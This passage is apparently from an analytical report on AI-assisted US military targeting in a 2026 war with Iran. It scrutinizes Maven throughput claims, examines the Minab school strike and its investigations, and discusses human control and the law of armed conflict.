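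Descriptions of what the number counted had already begun to change that month. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* gave the "ultimate goal" as 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, but its headline referred to targets instead.

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of NGA, repeated the goal in May 2025 (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). He called it a "new vision" that Army leaders were "trying" to meet. His sentence is nearly identical to Probasco's, so he was probably borrowing from her study, and his speech shouldn't count as separate evidence. He was also talking mainly about NGA Maven, the agency's image-analysis tool, which Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) distinguished from Palantir's MSS.

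After the war began, Sandboxx wrote that Maven can "nominate up to 1,000 targets for strikes per hour", without giving a source. This presents a goal as an existing capability, assigns to software what people were supposed to do, and omits the dismissals. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) stayed closer to the original, describing "a thousand decisions" as sorting 1,000 objects into friend or foe within an hour. It also said Maven produced more than 1,000 strike options on the first day of the war. That is a much slower rate, and the total is about the same as the number of targets US forces reported striking.

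Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* correctly described 1,000 decisions an hour as an objective, but then said Admiral Cooper had "seemingly confirmed" that the military had reached it. Cooper had said only that AI tools could turn work that took hours or days into seconds. He didn't say how many decisions his staff made, which would depend on how often they used the tools as well as how fast the tools worked.

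No official seems to have given 1,000 recommendations an hour as a measured result from Iran. The closest public statement about output came from a CENTCOM spokesperson, who gave no number. Katrina Manson recalled in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the spokesperson told her AI tools were helping to generate "points of interest".

### What 1,000 decisions an hour would require

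An hour has 3,600 seconds, so 1,000 decisions an hour means one every 3.6 seconds. Nobody could make them alone with any care. A group can share them, and the time available for each is then:

seconds per decision = 3,600 × number of people ÷ decisions per hour

At 1,000 recommendations per hour, a cell of 20 people, the size the corps used in its exercises, would have 72 seconds per target if one person reviewed each. If two people had to review each target, they would have 36 seconds. The Army would need about 83 people for one person to spend five minutes on each decision.

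Seventy-two seconds is plenty of time to reject a tractor as a target, but far too little to establish what a building is used for, choose a weapon and estimate the danger to people nearby. Probasco doesn't say how much of this work a single "decision" covers, but the goal is more plausible if a decision mostly means sorting candidate targets before the slower checks begin.

Most of the decisions could well be dismissals. In the earlier example of a detector looking for rare launchers, only about 15 percent of the flagged vehicles were launchers. At that rate, 1,000 decisions would produce about 150 targets and 850 dismissals.

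### Where the bottleneck was

Kept up for a whole day, 1,000 an hour comes to 24,000. That is 24 times the number of targets US forces struck on the first day of the war and about 70 times their daily average over the campaign. (The Army leaders' goal was for one hour, and they may have had in mind a short burst against a large army on the move.)

If MSS had supplied 24,000 good recommendations on 28 February, the rest of the process would have used about 4 percent of them. The bottleneck would have been the checks on each target or the supply of aircraft and weapons. Someone would also have had to dismiss the other 23,000 recommendations or let them go out of date.

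It's more likely that MSS produced far fewer, because the campaign didn't need a rate close to that. The first day's 1,000 targets average 42 an hour. A cell with 20 people always on duty could have spent almost half an hour on each target. CENTCOM hasn't disclosed how many people did the work or how many candidates they turned down, so outsiders can't calculate how long they actually had for each one. But even 20 people taking five minutes over each decision could make 5,760 decisions a day.

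Another bottleneck comes earlier, when detections are filtered before officers see them. Whitworth said NGA receives millions of detections a day, apparently from all over the world. Even one million a day is about 42,000 an hour, so officers making 1,000 decisions an hour could look at only 2.4 percent of them. Many detections must be repeats of the same truck or ship, which software can group together. But the detections still have to be filtered, and officers never get to make a decision about a launcher that the software filters out.

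### What the Scarlet Dragon exercises tested

The speed claims that are easiest to trace come from the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises. In the first one, in late 2020, soldiers and Marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open on a base in North Carolina. They passed the data to a Marine missile system, which hit the tank. Passing the target from one system to the other took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours. By August 2024 it took less than a minute, Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, said at a conference covered by Army Times.

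Much of that saving probably came from connecting computer systems. According to CSIS, Stanley said in March 2026 that people had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. An inflatable tank in an open field is a good way to test those connections, but it makes the other parts of targeting easy because it can't drive away and there is no doubt about what it represents.

The time for one handoff also doesn't give a rate, because a system that passes each target in a minute could pass one a day or, working on many at once, thousands an hour. The handoff is only one part of the kill chain. Whitworth said that in a recent exercise one targeting cell had cut the time between first sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes.

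The exercises got harder over the years. Other services and regional commands joined in October 2021, Space Force operations followed in February 2023, and NATO members took part that year. Soldiers were skeptical at first, and some later switched off algorithms when they noticed the accuracy dropping. Probasco found that General Kurilla judged the developers by how efficiently the corps could target instead of by whether they had finished planned pieces of software. That was a sensible way to manage the project, and it also gave everyone a reason to describe success in terms of targets and minutes.

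### Twenty people against 2,000

In the exercises, about 20 people using MSS matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco writes that the cell is widely regarded as the most efficient in American military history and that it "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. Taken literally, these figures mean MSS cut the number of people needed by 99 percent.

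It's unclear what "performance" means here. It could be the number of targets handled, the time each one took, the share that were correct, or some mixture of these. The Army hasn't published either group's scores.

The 2,000 figure is also suspicious because it is close to the total staff of the air operations center that ran the entire air war in 2003. The urgent-targets cell was one part of that center and worked with its other planners before any attack could go ahead, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*. "Benefitted from" could include everyone in the center. Later versions of the claim are worded less carefully. Whitworth said the cell itself had more than 2,000 people, and Chad Wahlquist of Palantir said he "saw stats" in which 2,000 intelligence officers had been reduced to 20, Sandboxx reports.

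If the 2003 number includes the supporting staff, the 2024 number should too. Palantir engineers worked beside the soldiers during the exercises, at least 21 companies contributed software, and other people collected the imagery and trained the detectors. Some of that work is done once and serves many units, so counting all of it toward one cell would be unfair, but the true ratio is probably well below 100 to 1.

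The two groups also worked in very different conditions. In 2003 the team had to estimate the danger to civilians before each strike and look for a weapon or an approach that would reduce it, as Stutz described from the operations center in *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (2003). Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercise can practice the same estimate, but they fire their live rounds at practice targets. The organizers know where every target is, though, so mistakes are much easier to count than in a war.

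The 2003 cell's planners could already decide within minutes whether to strike, so doing the same work with 20 people mainly saves labor. That could matter a great deal to a headquarters short of analysts, without making any single strike faster.

Colonel O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on MSS, said on a podcast that the system let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*, which relies on The Economist. That would reduce a group of 2,000 to 200 people rather than 20. Both figures could be right, because planning a whole operation involves more than handling urgent targets. The tenfold reduction is a better guide to a campaign like the one in Iran, although it comes from a classified study that outsiders can't check.

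Nobody has published a newer comparison. In 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco still used the 20-person result, which they dated to "several years ago", in a piece for CSET, the Georgetown center that published the original study. MSS has changed a lot since that study, and CSIS says its performance has improved dramatically but gives no figure.

### From under 100 targets a day to 5,000

People who repeat the NGA official's figures from Manson's book disagree about what rose to 1,000 and then 5,000 a day. TechYes, summarizing the book, describes the United States as "hitting" that many targets, while CSIS describes a tenfold and then a fivefold gain in "targeting speed". GZERO Media's reading is the most charitable: MSS could "process" that many targets.

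Even on that reading, 5,000 a day averages 208 an hour, about a fifth of the Army's goal. If the official was right about MSS with language models, it wasn't processing 1,000 an hour around the clock, though it could have done so for five hours a day.

A fivefold gain from language models would also require a particular division of labor. Suppose reading and writing take up a share *p* of the time spent on a target, and language models make that part *k* times faster. The overall gain is:

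gain = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*)

If language models make the text work ten times faster, that work must have taken about 89 percent of the original time (*p* = 0.89) for the overall gain to reach five. Even if the models eliminated the text work, it must have taken 80 percent. A share that large is possible for a target with a thick file of reports, but much less likely for a truck that an analyst identifies from a picture.

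Manson's book also contains actual counts from the corps's support for Ukraine after the Russian invasion of 2022. According to Kraus, the corps used Maven to help it pass Ukraine 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on the busiest, or about 11 an hour. The most MSS could do may be higher, because the Americans were also deciding what to share, Ukraine had few long-range weapons at first, and the detectors have since improved. But unlike any of the larger numbers, this one counts possible targets that people in a real war found, judged worth passing on and sent.

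### Usage and tokens

The wartime usage figures that the Pentagon gave Breaking Defense are also hard to interpret. The 89 percent rise on classified networks could refer to logins, hours or requests. If the rise is measured from February, when the staff were already preparing for war, use may already have been high, and the increase would understate the difference between war and peace.

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes. Breaking Defense wrongly defines tokens as mathematical operations, but a large model performs billions of operations for each token. An English word averages about 1.3 tokens, so the wartime peak of about 20 billion tokens in a day is roughly 15 billion words, or 300,000 reports of 100 pages each.

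Tokens include what goes into the model as well as what comes out, so 300,000 reports' worth of tokens can include the same information many times. If an officer asks ten questions about one report and the software sends the whole report to the model each time, the count includes that report ten times. AI agents also add to the total by reprocessing their instructions and earlier results at each step.

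Automatic work of this kind probably made up much of the peak. According to Breaking Defense, a heavy individual user, such as someone writing code with AI, uses up to 250,000 tokens a day. At that rate, 80,000 people would be needed to use 20 billion in a day, and MSS had just over 50,000 users in May. The peak was about 45 times the earlier one, which must have been around 440 million tokens, so staff were either using language models in new ways or letting software call them far more often.

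The token total doesn't measure targeting, because it includes tasks such as summarizing a fuel report and excludes computer-vision detections. It is more useful for planning computing capacity. Stanley said his biggest fear was no longer the adversary but whether the department could keep up with demand for computing power.

| Figure | Source | What it counts | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour | Probasco, repeated by Whitworth | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target | Army goal |
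| Up to 1,000 an hour | Sandboxx | Targets Maven nominates | Wartime article with no source for the figure |
| 743 minutes, later under 1 | Army Times | Time to hand over one target | Scarlet Dragon exercises |
| 20 people against 2,000 | Probasco | Staff behind similar "performance" | Exercises compared with the 2003 Iraq war |
| One-tenth of the manpower | Hvylya | Staff needed to plan an Iraq-scale operation | Classified study |
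| Under 100, then 1,000, then 5,000 a day | GZERO Media and CSIS, from Manson | Probably targets processed | Unnamed official's estimate |
| 70 on some days, 267 at most | Kraus, from Manson | Possible targets passed to Ukraine | Real operations after the 2022 invasion |
| Up 89 percent | Breaking Defense | Use of MSS on classified networks | Iran war |
| About 20 billion tokens | Breaking Defense | Text that language models read and wrote on a peak day | Iran war |

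## The Minab school strike and who or what was at fault

An American missile almost certainly destroyed Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab on the first morning of the war. More than 150 people died, most of them children, and no other reported strike in the war has killed as many. Within days, critics suspected that AI had played a part. Most of the evidence since then suggests the cause was a database that still described the school as part of a naval base, but that doesn't explain why nobody caught the mistake or show whether Maven made it more likely.

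### A school on a former naval site

Minab is about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's Revolutionary Guard has a naval base there, and the school building used to belong to the base. Satellite images show that a wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016, according to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts the school less than 100 yards from the naval installation. An outer wall still enclosed both, which is probably why some describe the school as on the base and others as next to it.

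More than 30 Iranian schools share the name, which means "Good Tree". They serve families with close ties to the Guard or other state institutions, according to the Associated Press article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Some of the Minab pupils were the children of officers on the base, and others were local. Boys and girls studied there in separate rooms, though news reports usually call it a girls' school.

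The school was not hard to find. Albergotti writes that it had its own website and murals in the yard, and that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

In a 13 July letter on the U.S. Senate (2026) website, 25 Democratic senators cited press reports that an American analyst had noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst entered the remark in a digital intelligence tool that wasn't connected to the official targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a similar account, and said the people who prepared the targets didn't know the building was a school.

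The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its data by hand. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system called MARS. In 2020, Congress's audit office reported long-standing deficiencies. Some of the target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, so the Minab entry was not an isolated case.

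### The morning of 28 February

28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and hundreds of pupils are thought to have been in the building. Bombs began falling on Tehran around 9:40. When the news reached Minab, teachers telephoned parents to fetch their children early. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing.

A father who lived nearby picked up his ten-year-old son. He offered a lift to two relatives, aged six and seven, but they said their own father was coming. Ten minutes after leaving, he heard the explosions. A Minab resident told this story to the Associated Press, which checked details of such accounts against lists of the dead.

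The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound, according to the AP's analysis of satellite images. Amnesty International counted 12 structures hit besides the school and concluded that guided weapons had hit the school directly. If so, the school was hit because someone had chosen the building as an aim point, not because a missile missed the base.

A public health clinic on the site was also hit. According to NPR, satellite images show that it got its own wall in about 2024, and it opened in 2025. If planners aimed at the clinic too, they missed two changes at the site, about a decade apart. Connecting the 2019 note to the database might have saved the school, but it couldn't have saved the clinic, which didn't exist in 2019.

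### Why the death tolls differ

By evening, doctors at the local hospital estimated that they had at least 108 bodies and warned that this was probably an undercount. State media reported about 150 dead the next day and 168 soon afterward. In May, Al-Monitor (2026) published a breakdown from Iranian state media that adds up to 155: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and one other adult.

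| Source | Dead |
|---|---|
| Iranian state media, March | 168 |
| Iranian state media, in Al-Monitor | 155 |
| Amnesty International | 156 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 |
| NPR, March | At least 165 |
| Senators' letter, July | At least 175 |

The difference comes partly from the condition of the bodies. Rescuers carried limbs and torsos to the hospital, and many parts were unrecognizable, so anyone counting remains could easily have counted some victims twice or missed others. Independent researchers couldn't visit the site, Iran had shut down the internet, and families feared punishment for talking to foreigners. For months there was no public list of the victims' names.

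The number 168 has also become a political symbol. Iran's soccer players wore it on gold pins when they arrived at the World Cup, and the country's negotiating team called itself "Minab 168". Iran's government therefore has a reason not to revise the figure, though that doesn't mean the figure is wrong.

Airwars did the most careful count. It spent months identifying 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, 26 school staff and five parents. It puts the death toll between 157 and 168. The senators' "at least 175" is above that range. They presented it as a reported figure that included about 120 children, and didn't say who the other dead were. The counts of children differ much less, at 120 to 123 in the two detailed lists, so the dispute is mostly about how many adults died.

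### From denial to a preliminary finding

The CIA at first told President Trump that the missile didn't look American, because its fins seemed too low for a Tomahawk cruise missile. The agency dropped that view within 24 hours, according to Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. On 9 March Trump still suggested that Iran might have fired a Tomahawk, calling it a "very generic" weapon that other countries buy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that only a handful of allied nations have Tomahawks, and neither Iran nor Israel does.

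American investigators had already reached a different view. On 5 March Reuters reported that they thought US forces were probably responsible (Al-Monitor, 2026). Six days later the New York Times published the inquiry's preliminary findings, citing unnamed officials and others who knew about it. The inquiry found that US forces had been attacking the base and hit the school by mistake. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (Oman Observer, 2026) reports that CENTCOM officers created the coordinates from outdated DIA data. *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that the DIA's "target coding" labeled the school a military target when the agency passed it to CENTCOM.

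The administration hasn't formally accepted that finding. Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. Around the end of that month he told reporters that he hadn't read the Pentagon's report and didn't think "it was us".

### The unreleased investigation

The Pentagon gave the formal investigation to an officer from outside CENTCOM, whom it hasn't publicly named, according to Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). The officer submitted findings to CENTCOM in April. On 19 May Cooper told the House Armed Services Committee that the school was "on an active IRGC [Revolutionary Guard] cruise missile base" and that this made the case "more complex than the average strike".

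Cooper was answering Representative Adam Smith, the committee's top Democrat, who had said that what happened was "pretty clear" and that the US still hadn't taken responsibility after 80 days. Smith noted that in earlier cases the Pentagon had accepted initial responsibility before finishing its investigation. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that archived copies of the school's website place it next to the Guard's compound. Nearby missiles could explain why US forces attacked the area, but they don't make a school a military target.

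After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Defense Department admitted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. The Minab inquiry was bound to take longer because it had to go back through years of records, but the Pentagon had also left out a normal step. Analysts completed the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week. As of early July, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), nobody had ordered the third stage, a review of all the available intelligence, usually by DIA analysts.

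CNN's sources gave different reasons for the delay of the DIA review. One said it couldn't run at the same time as the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claims about the damage and the agency's director later lost his job. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* adds that CENTCOM had "locked down" the interviews with those involved, so only a few officers could read them. Commanders who were still bombing Iran may therefore not have learned what had gone wrong.

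Members of Congress have written to Defense Secretary Hegseth at least twice. In March more than 120 Democrats asked how far the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran and whether it planned to investigate Minab as a war crime. The 25 senators who wrote in July also addressed Cooper, and set a deadline of 20 July for four things:

- the complete, unredacted investigation
- an unclassified version for the public
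- a plan to prevent similar errors
- a briefing for Congress

They wrote that Minab would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991 if the reports were true. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, also said Congress hadn't been told enough and that he expected a full report. Hegseth has said only that the report will come out "when the appropriate time is right". O'Connor reported that it still hadn't come out by late November.

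Cooper also told senators that CENTCOM had "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" it had used. He was answering Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's question about 22 schools, according to *‘Have You Investigated Those Claims’ of Civilians Killed by US in Iran?*, an article on the Antiwar.com blog. Cooper acknowledged at the hearing that CENTCOM hadn't investigated other claims of civilian deaths, so the single investigation doesn't mean there was only one mistake.

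### The UN mission's legal finding

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, a group of independent experts, published its conclusions on 17 September. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks that killed civilians, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The finding covered the Minab school and a sports complex in the city of Lamerd. (CENTCOM denies striking Lamerd.)

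"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission also didn't have to show that anyone meant to kill children. It found that the building was clearly identifiable as a school and showed no sign of military use, and that American forces had failed to update their intelligence or confirm what the building was. In the mission's view this was worse than negligence, because US forces attacked while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Trump's statement that nobody attacked the school on purpose doesn't rebut that finding.

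The UN mission says the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site without adequately verifying it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This is hard to reconcile with the accounts of unnamed US officials, who describe an old database entry instead. The accounts could both be true if planners attacked the base because they thought a commander was there, and an old record listed the school as one of the base's buildings.

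### The outdated record

Photographs, video and the school's website show that the building was a school and that it stood behind its own wall. They also make an American Tomahawk by far the most likely weapon. Almost everything known about decisions inside the US military, including the 2019 note and the DIA's coding, comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished investigation.

Their account of a bad record is still convincing. It has stayed much the same from March to July across several news organizations, although some may have spoken to the same people. It also fits the physical evidence, because US forces hit the school along with the base's buildings, as they would have if planners thought the school was still one of them.

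Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blamed people, not AI. They described the compound as a deliberate target, probably from a list that the US had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would normally recheck such a target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they saw something odd, they could ask for computer vision to compare old and new images. Nobody has said whether anyone asked for this comparison at Minab.

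That article came out less than three weeks after the strike, and later reporting conflicts with parts of it. Albergotti wrote that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. But in July three sources told CNN that senior officials had received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that the officials put the targets on the strike list anyway. The three sources said this led directly to the strike on the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

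Old photographs don't fully explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images were seven years old, so they were taken in about 2019. The wall was up by 2016. If both dates are right, the planners' images showed a separate walled plot, and someone looking at them could have asked what was in it.

A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting, the optional check on what a site is for, would be unthinkable before strikes on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it isn't clear whether the review included vetting. Shanahan, Project Maven's former head, said there was no excuse for a command that didn't verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field, which had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people for targeting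 jobs.

The record was wrong, and people's failure to update it is only part of the explanation. An analyst noticed the school in 2019 and wrote it down, but the organization had bought tools that didn't share their data, and it then relied on the database that lacked the note.

### Maven's part

Maven is meant to connect separate databases, but no public account makes clear whether the tool with the 2019 note was one of its sources. Either the note was in Maven and nobody saw it, or Maven gave staff a single view of the site that lacked the most important fact.

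MSS very probably handled the target at some point, given how widely US forces used it. It may only have displayed the DIA's entry and tracked the building through the target board, or it may also have ranked the site as a priority or suggested a weapon. The Decoder's article doesn't show that AI picked the school, though its headline makes that easy to assume by mentioning AI target selection and the missed note together. No official or leaked finding has identified an AI recommendation to strike the building, and the Times's sources say that CENTCOM officers created the coordinates.

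Software could more easily have played a part if the mission's claim about a commander is correct, because someone would have had to match a new tip about a person to a place, and MSS is built to do that kind of matching. But nobody has reported that it did so here.

The senators refer to reports that "warnings were made in the system" about the age of the intelligence. These warnings complicate the argument that the software was at fault. It isn't clear which system that was, or whether a person or a program wrote them. If a program did, the software correctly flagged the age of the intelligence and people overrode it, which would be close to the opposite of automation bias.

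CENTCOM could settle much of this with its logs, which should record who nominated the building and when, what MSS displayed about it, and who dismissed the warnings.

### Speed and the cuts to civilian-protection staff

After strikes killed civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress told the Pentagon to do more to prevent such deaths. The Biden administration set up teams that helped commanders check that targets were military, warned them about civilians nearby and suggested smaller weapons. Hegseth cut these teams by 90 percent. An unnamed US official told NPR that CENTCOM had only one person left doing this work.

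Cuts to the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence also stopped its work on updating the no-strike list, according to Wes Bryant, who led civilian harm assessments there. A former Pentagon official told the AP that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason for bypassing the warnings, which suggests that commanders put speed first.

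The timing counts against this explanation. The school had been missing from the targeting database for years before Hegseth became defense secretary in 2025. Bryant, who joined the office in 2024, said it was well known at the Pentagon at the time that the no-strike list was out of date. The teams hadn't fixed the Minab entry while they were at full size, although they might have done so if they had stayed that way for another year.

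The pace of the campaign is an even weaker explanation, because this building was hit on the first morning, before staff had to rush to replace targets they had already struck. The administration had spent weeks planning the war, as the 25 senators pointed out, and checking the targets was feasible. If it took two hours to compare each of the first day's 1,000 targets with recent images and a public map, the whole job would take 2,000 hours, or one 40-hour week for 50 people.

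Those numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that staffing mattered more than the speed of the software. The rush could have come in the last days before the war, when commanders added targets to the strike list. If so, MSS may have helped create it by letting them prepare far more targets than their staff could check. Critics such as Feldstein worry about this, but CENTCOM hasn't published anything that would confirm it.

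### Would the school have been struck without AI?

The strike would probably have happened without Maven. The wrong record existed long before the Maven Smart System, and the US military has made the same kind of mistake without any AI. After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin", according to TRT World. In 2003, American planners prepared thousands of aim points without Maven. A naval base 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz would have been high on almost any list of first-day targets, especially if it held cruise missiles, as Cooper says.

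The best argument that faster targeting tools contributed to the school strike is that US forces hit as many as 13 buildings in the compound. With slower tools, planners might have attacked only the most important buildings and left out one with no recent military activity. There is no evidence for this yet.

Albergotti argues instead that more AI could have prevented the strike. A program that searched the web for every address on the target list could well have found the school's website. Computer vision would have helped less, because it can't tell a building's purpose from its roof. Shabibi (2026) writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is still no evidence for the broader claim that Maven makes strikes safer or more accurate.

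### Changes to Maven and target review

By September, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to MSS, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM has added more public information about civilian activity and tightened the procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. The Pentagon hasn't published a list of the changes, so outsiders can't tell how well they work.

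The same article reports that Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. This is closer to an admission than anything he said in May.

The changes are aimed at the right weakness, and they suggest that officials think Maven could have done more to catch the error, but they don't show that Maven caused the error. Pentagon officials say Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself, and it still can't correct the official database. An analyst who sees a flag has to get the record changed, or the old entry will remain for the next planner.

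Flags also create work, because someone has to open each flagged file and commanders have to be willing to wait. Suppose a list has 9,000 planned targets, ten of which are really schools or clinics. A check that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others will produce about 460 flags, nearly all of them false alarms. According to CNN's sources, commanders had warnings about old intelligence before 28 February and went ahead without the review.

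## How much control people had over AI-assisted strikes

Admiral Cooper's assurance that people made every final decision in Iran could mean that a person approved each strike, that the person understood the evidence for it, or that the person had the time and authority to refuse. An officer might approve a strike without reading the file, and so without understanding the evidence. Another might read the file closely and have doubts, but lack the time to look into them or the authority to delay the attack.

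### What officials have claimed

Cooper's statements are about approval, and there is little reason to doubt them. In Stanley's demonstration a person had to choose each weapon, and nobody has identified an Iranian target that the military attacked using MSS without a person's approval. But CENTCOM hasn't released any approval records, and Congress seems to know little more than the public. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* does quote one member of the Armed Services Committee, Rob Wittman, as confident that there is a human in the loop.

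Officials have implied, but not stated, that people understood the evidence. Stanley told Congress in May that Maven's engineers had built tools to "amplify human judgment", which describes what the tools were meant to do. The staff who prepared the Minab target reportedly didn't know it was a school, so people apparently approved at least one target without understanding what it was. One case isn't enough to tell how common this was among 13,000 targets.

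Cooper's wording implies that officers could reject a target, but neither he nor Stanley has said how long they had to decide or how often they did so. Stanley testified that the software had cut "targeting timelines" from days to seconds, and the time needed to "synchronize targeting" in CENTCOM's region from weeks to hours. Neither figure measures how long officers spent on review. The figure in seconds probably refers to a step that the software performs, because nobody could read a file that quickly.

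### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify what levels are appropriate. It also doesn't require a person to approve every target, since it permits weapons that select their own targets, though senior officials must usually review these weapons first. Defense One reported that department policy requires people to select all targets, which goes further than the directive.

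The directive applies to weapon systems, so it probably doesn't cover MSS when staff use it as a map, a database or a planning tool. It is less clear whether the directive applies when MSS sends an order straight to a weapon. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that finds possible targets, points them out to an operator and ranks them, provided the operator selects the target. MSS performs these functions, but it is separate software that serves many weapons. If Pentagon lawyers have decided whether MSS and a missile together count as one weapon system, they haven't made the decision public.

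A policy on autonomous weapons might not matter much here, because a weapon counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the target, however quickly. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the most urgent problem is the spread of modern AI into many more military uses, rather than autonomy. A policy on autonomous weapons doesn't address most of those uses.

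A directive is also easier to change than a law. One expert told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives without Congress. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board gives the Pentagon one way to do that.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The law of armed conflict applies whatever software a headquarters uses. It places three main duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks:

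- Distinction: they may direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian buildings.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if they should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.
- Precaution: they must take constant care to spare civilians. This includes doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce the harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

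Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the duty of precaution. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. An article in the law and policy journal Just Security still treats the duty as binding on the United States, because customary international law contains a corresponding rule.

Approving a strike doesn't by itself satisfy any of these duties. If software correctly identifies a military target and an officer approves it without checking when she could have, she may not have broken any rule about distinction, but she has failed to take precautions. She can use software to carry out that duty, but she can't hand the duty over to it. The law therefore comes closer to requiring that she understand what she is approving and have a real chance to refuse than to requiring her signature.

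### What "feasible" means for planned and sudden targets

Governments generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. What is feasible therefore depends heavily on the time available.

If planners add a weapons workshop to a target list in October and aircraft attack it in February, the planners have months to get new satellite pictures, look at public maps, and find out what the neighboring buildings are for and when people are there. They can schedule the attack for the middle of the night and choose a bomb that won't bring down the apartments next door. Shortly before the attack, they can check again in case the workshop has closed. It would be hard to argue that any of these steps was impossible.

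If a mobile launcher appears at noon and is preparing to fire, the only feasible checks may be to confirm it with another sensor, search the no-strike list and look at live video for people nearby. The officer doesn't need to be certain, but the duty still applies. If the launcher is parked and the drone can stay overhead for an hour, waiting is also feasible.

Most targets in the first 38 days were planned, so any shortage of time was often at least partly due to the pace commanders chose. A commander who approves 1,000 targets for one morning, when approving 500 would have left time to check them all, can't easily blame missed checks on a lack of time.

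AI may also make the legal standard more demanding. If a program can compare old and new pictures of every planned target overnight, the comparison is feasible, and skipping it is harder to excuse than when it would have taken analysts a month.

### Cadets and the public with an unreliable adviser

A reviewer with plenty of time may still defer to the machine, a tendency called automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured it in May 2025 in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The study compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same exercise in 2022 and were also university-educated and no older than 25.

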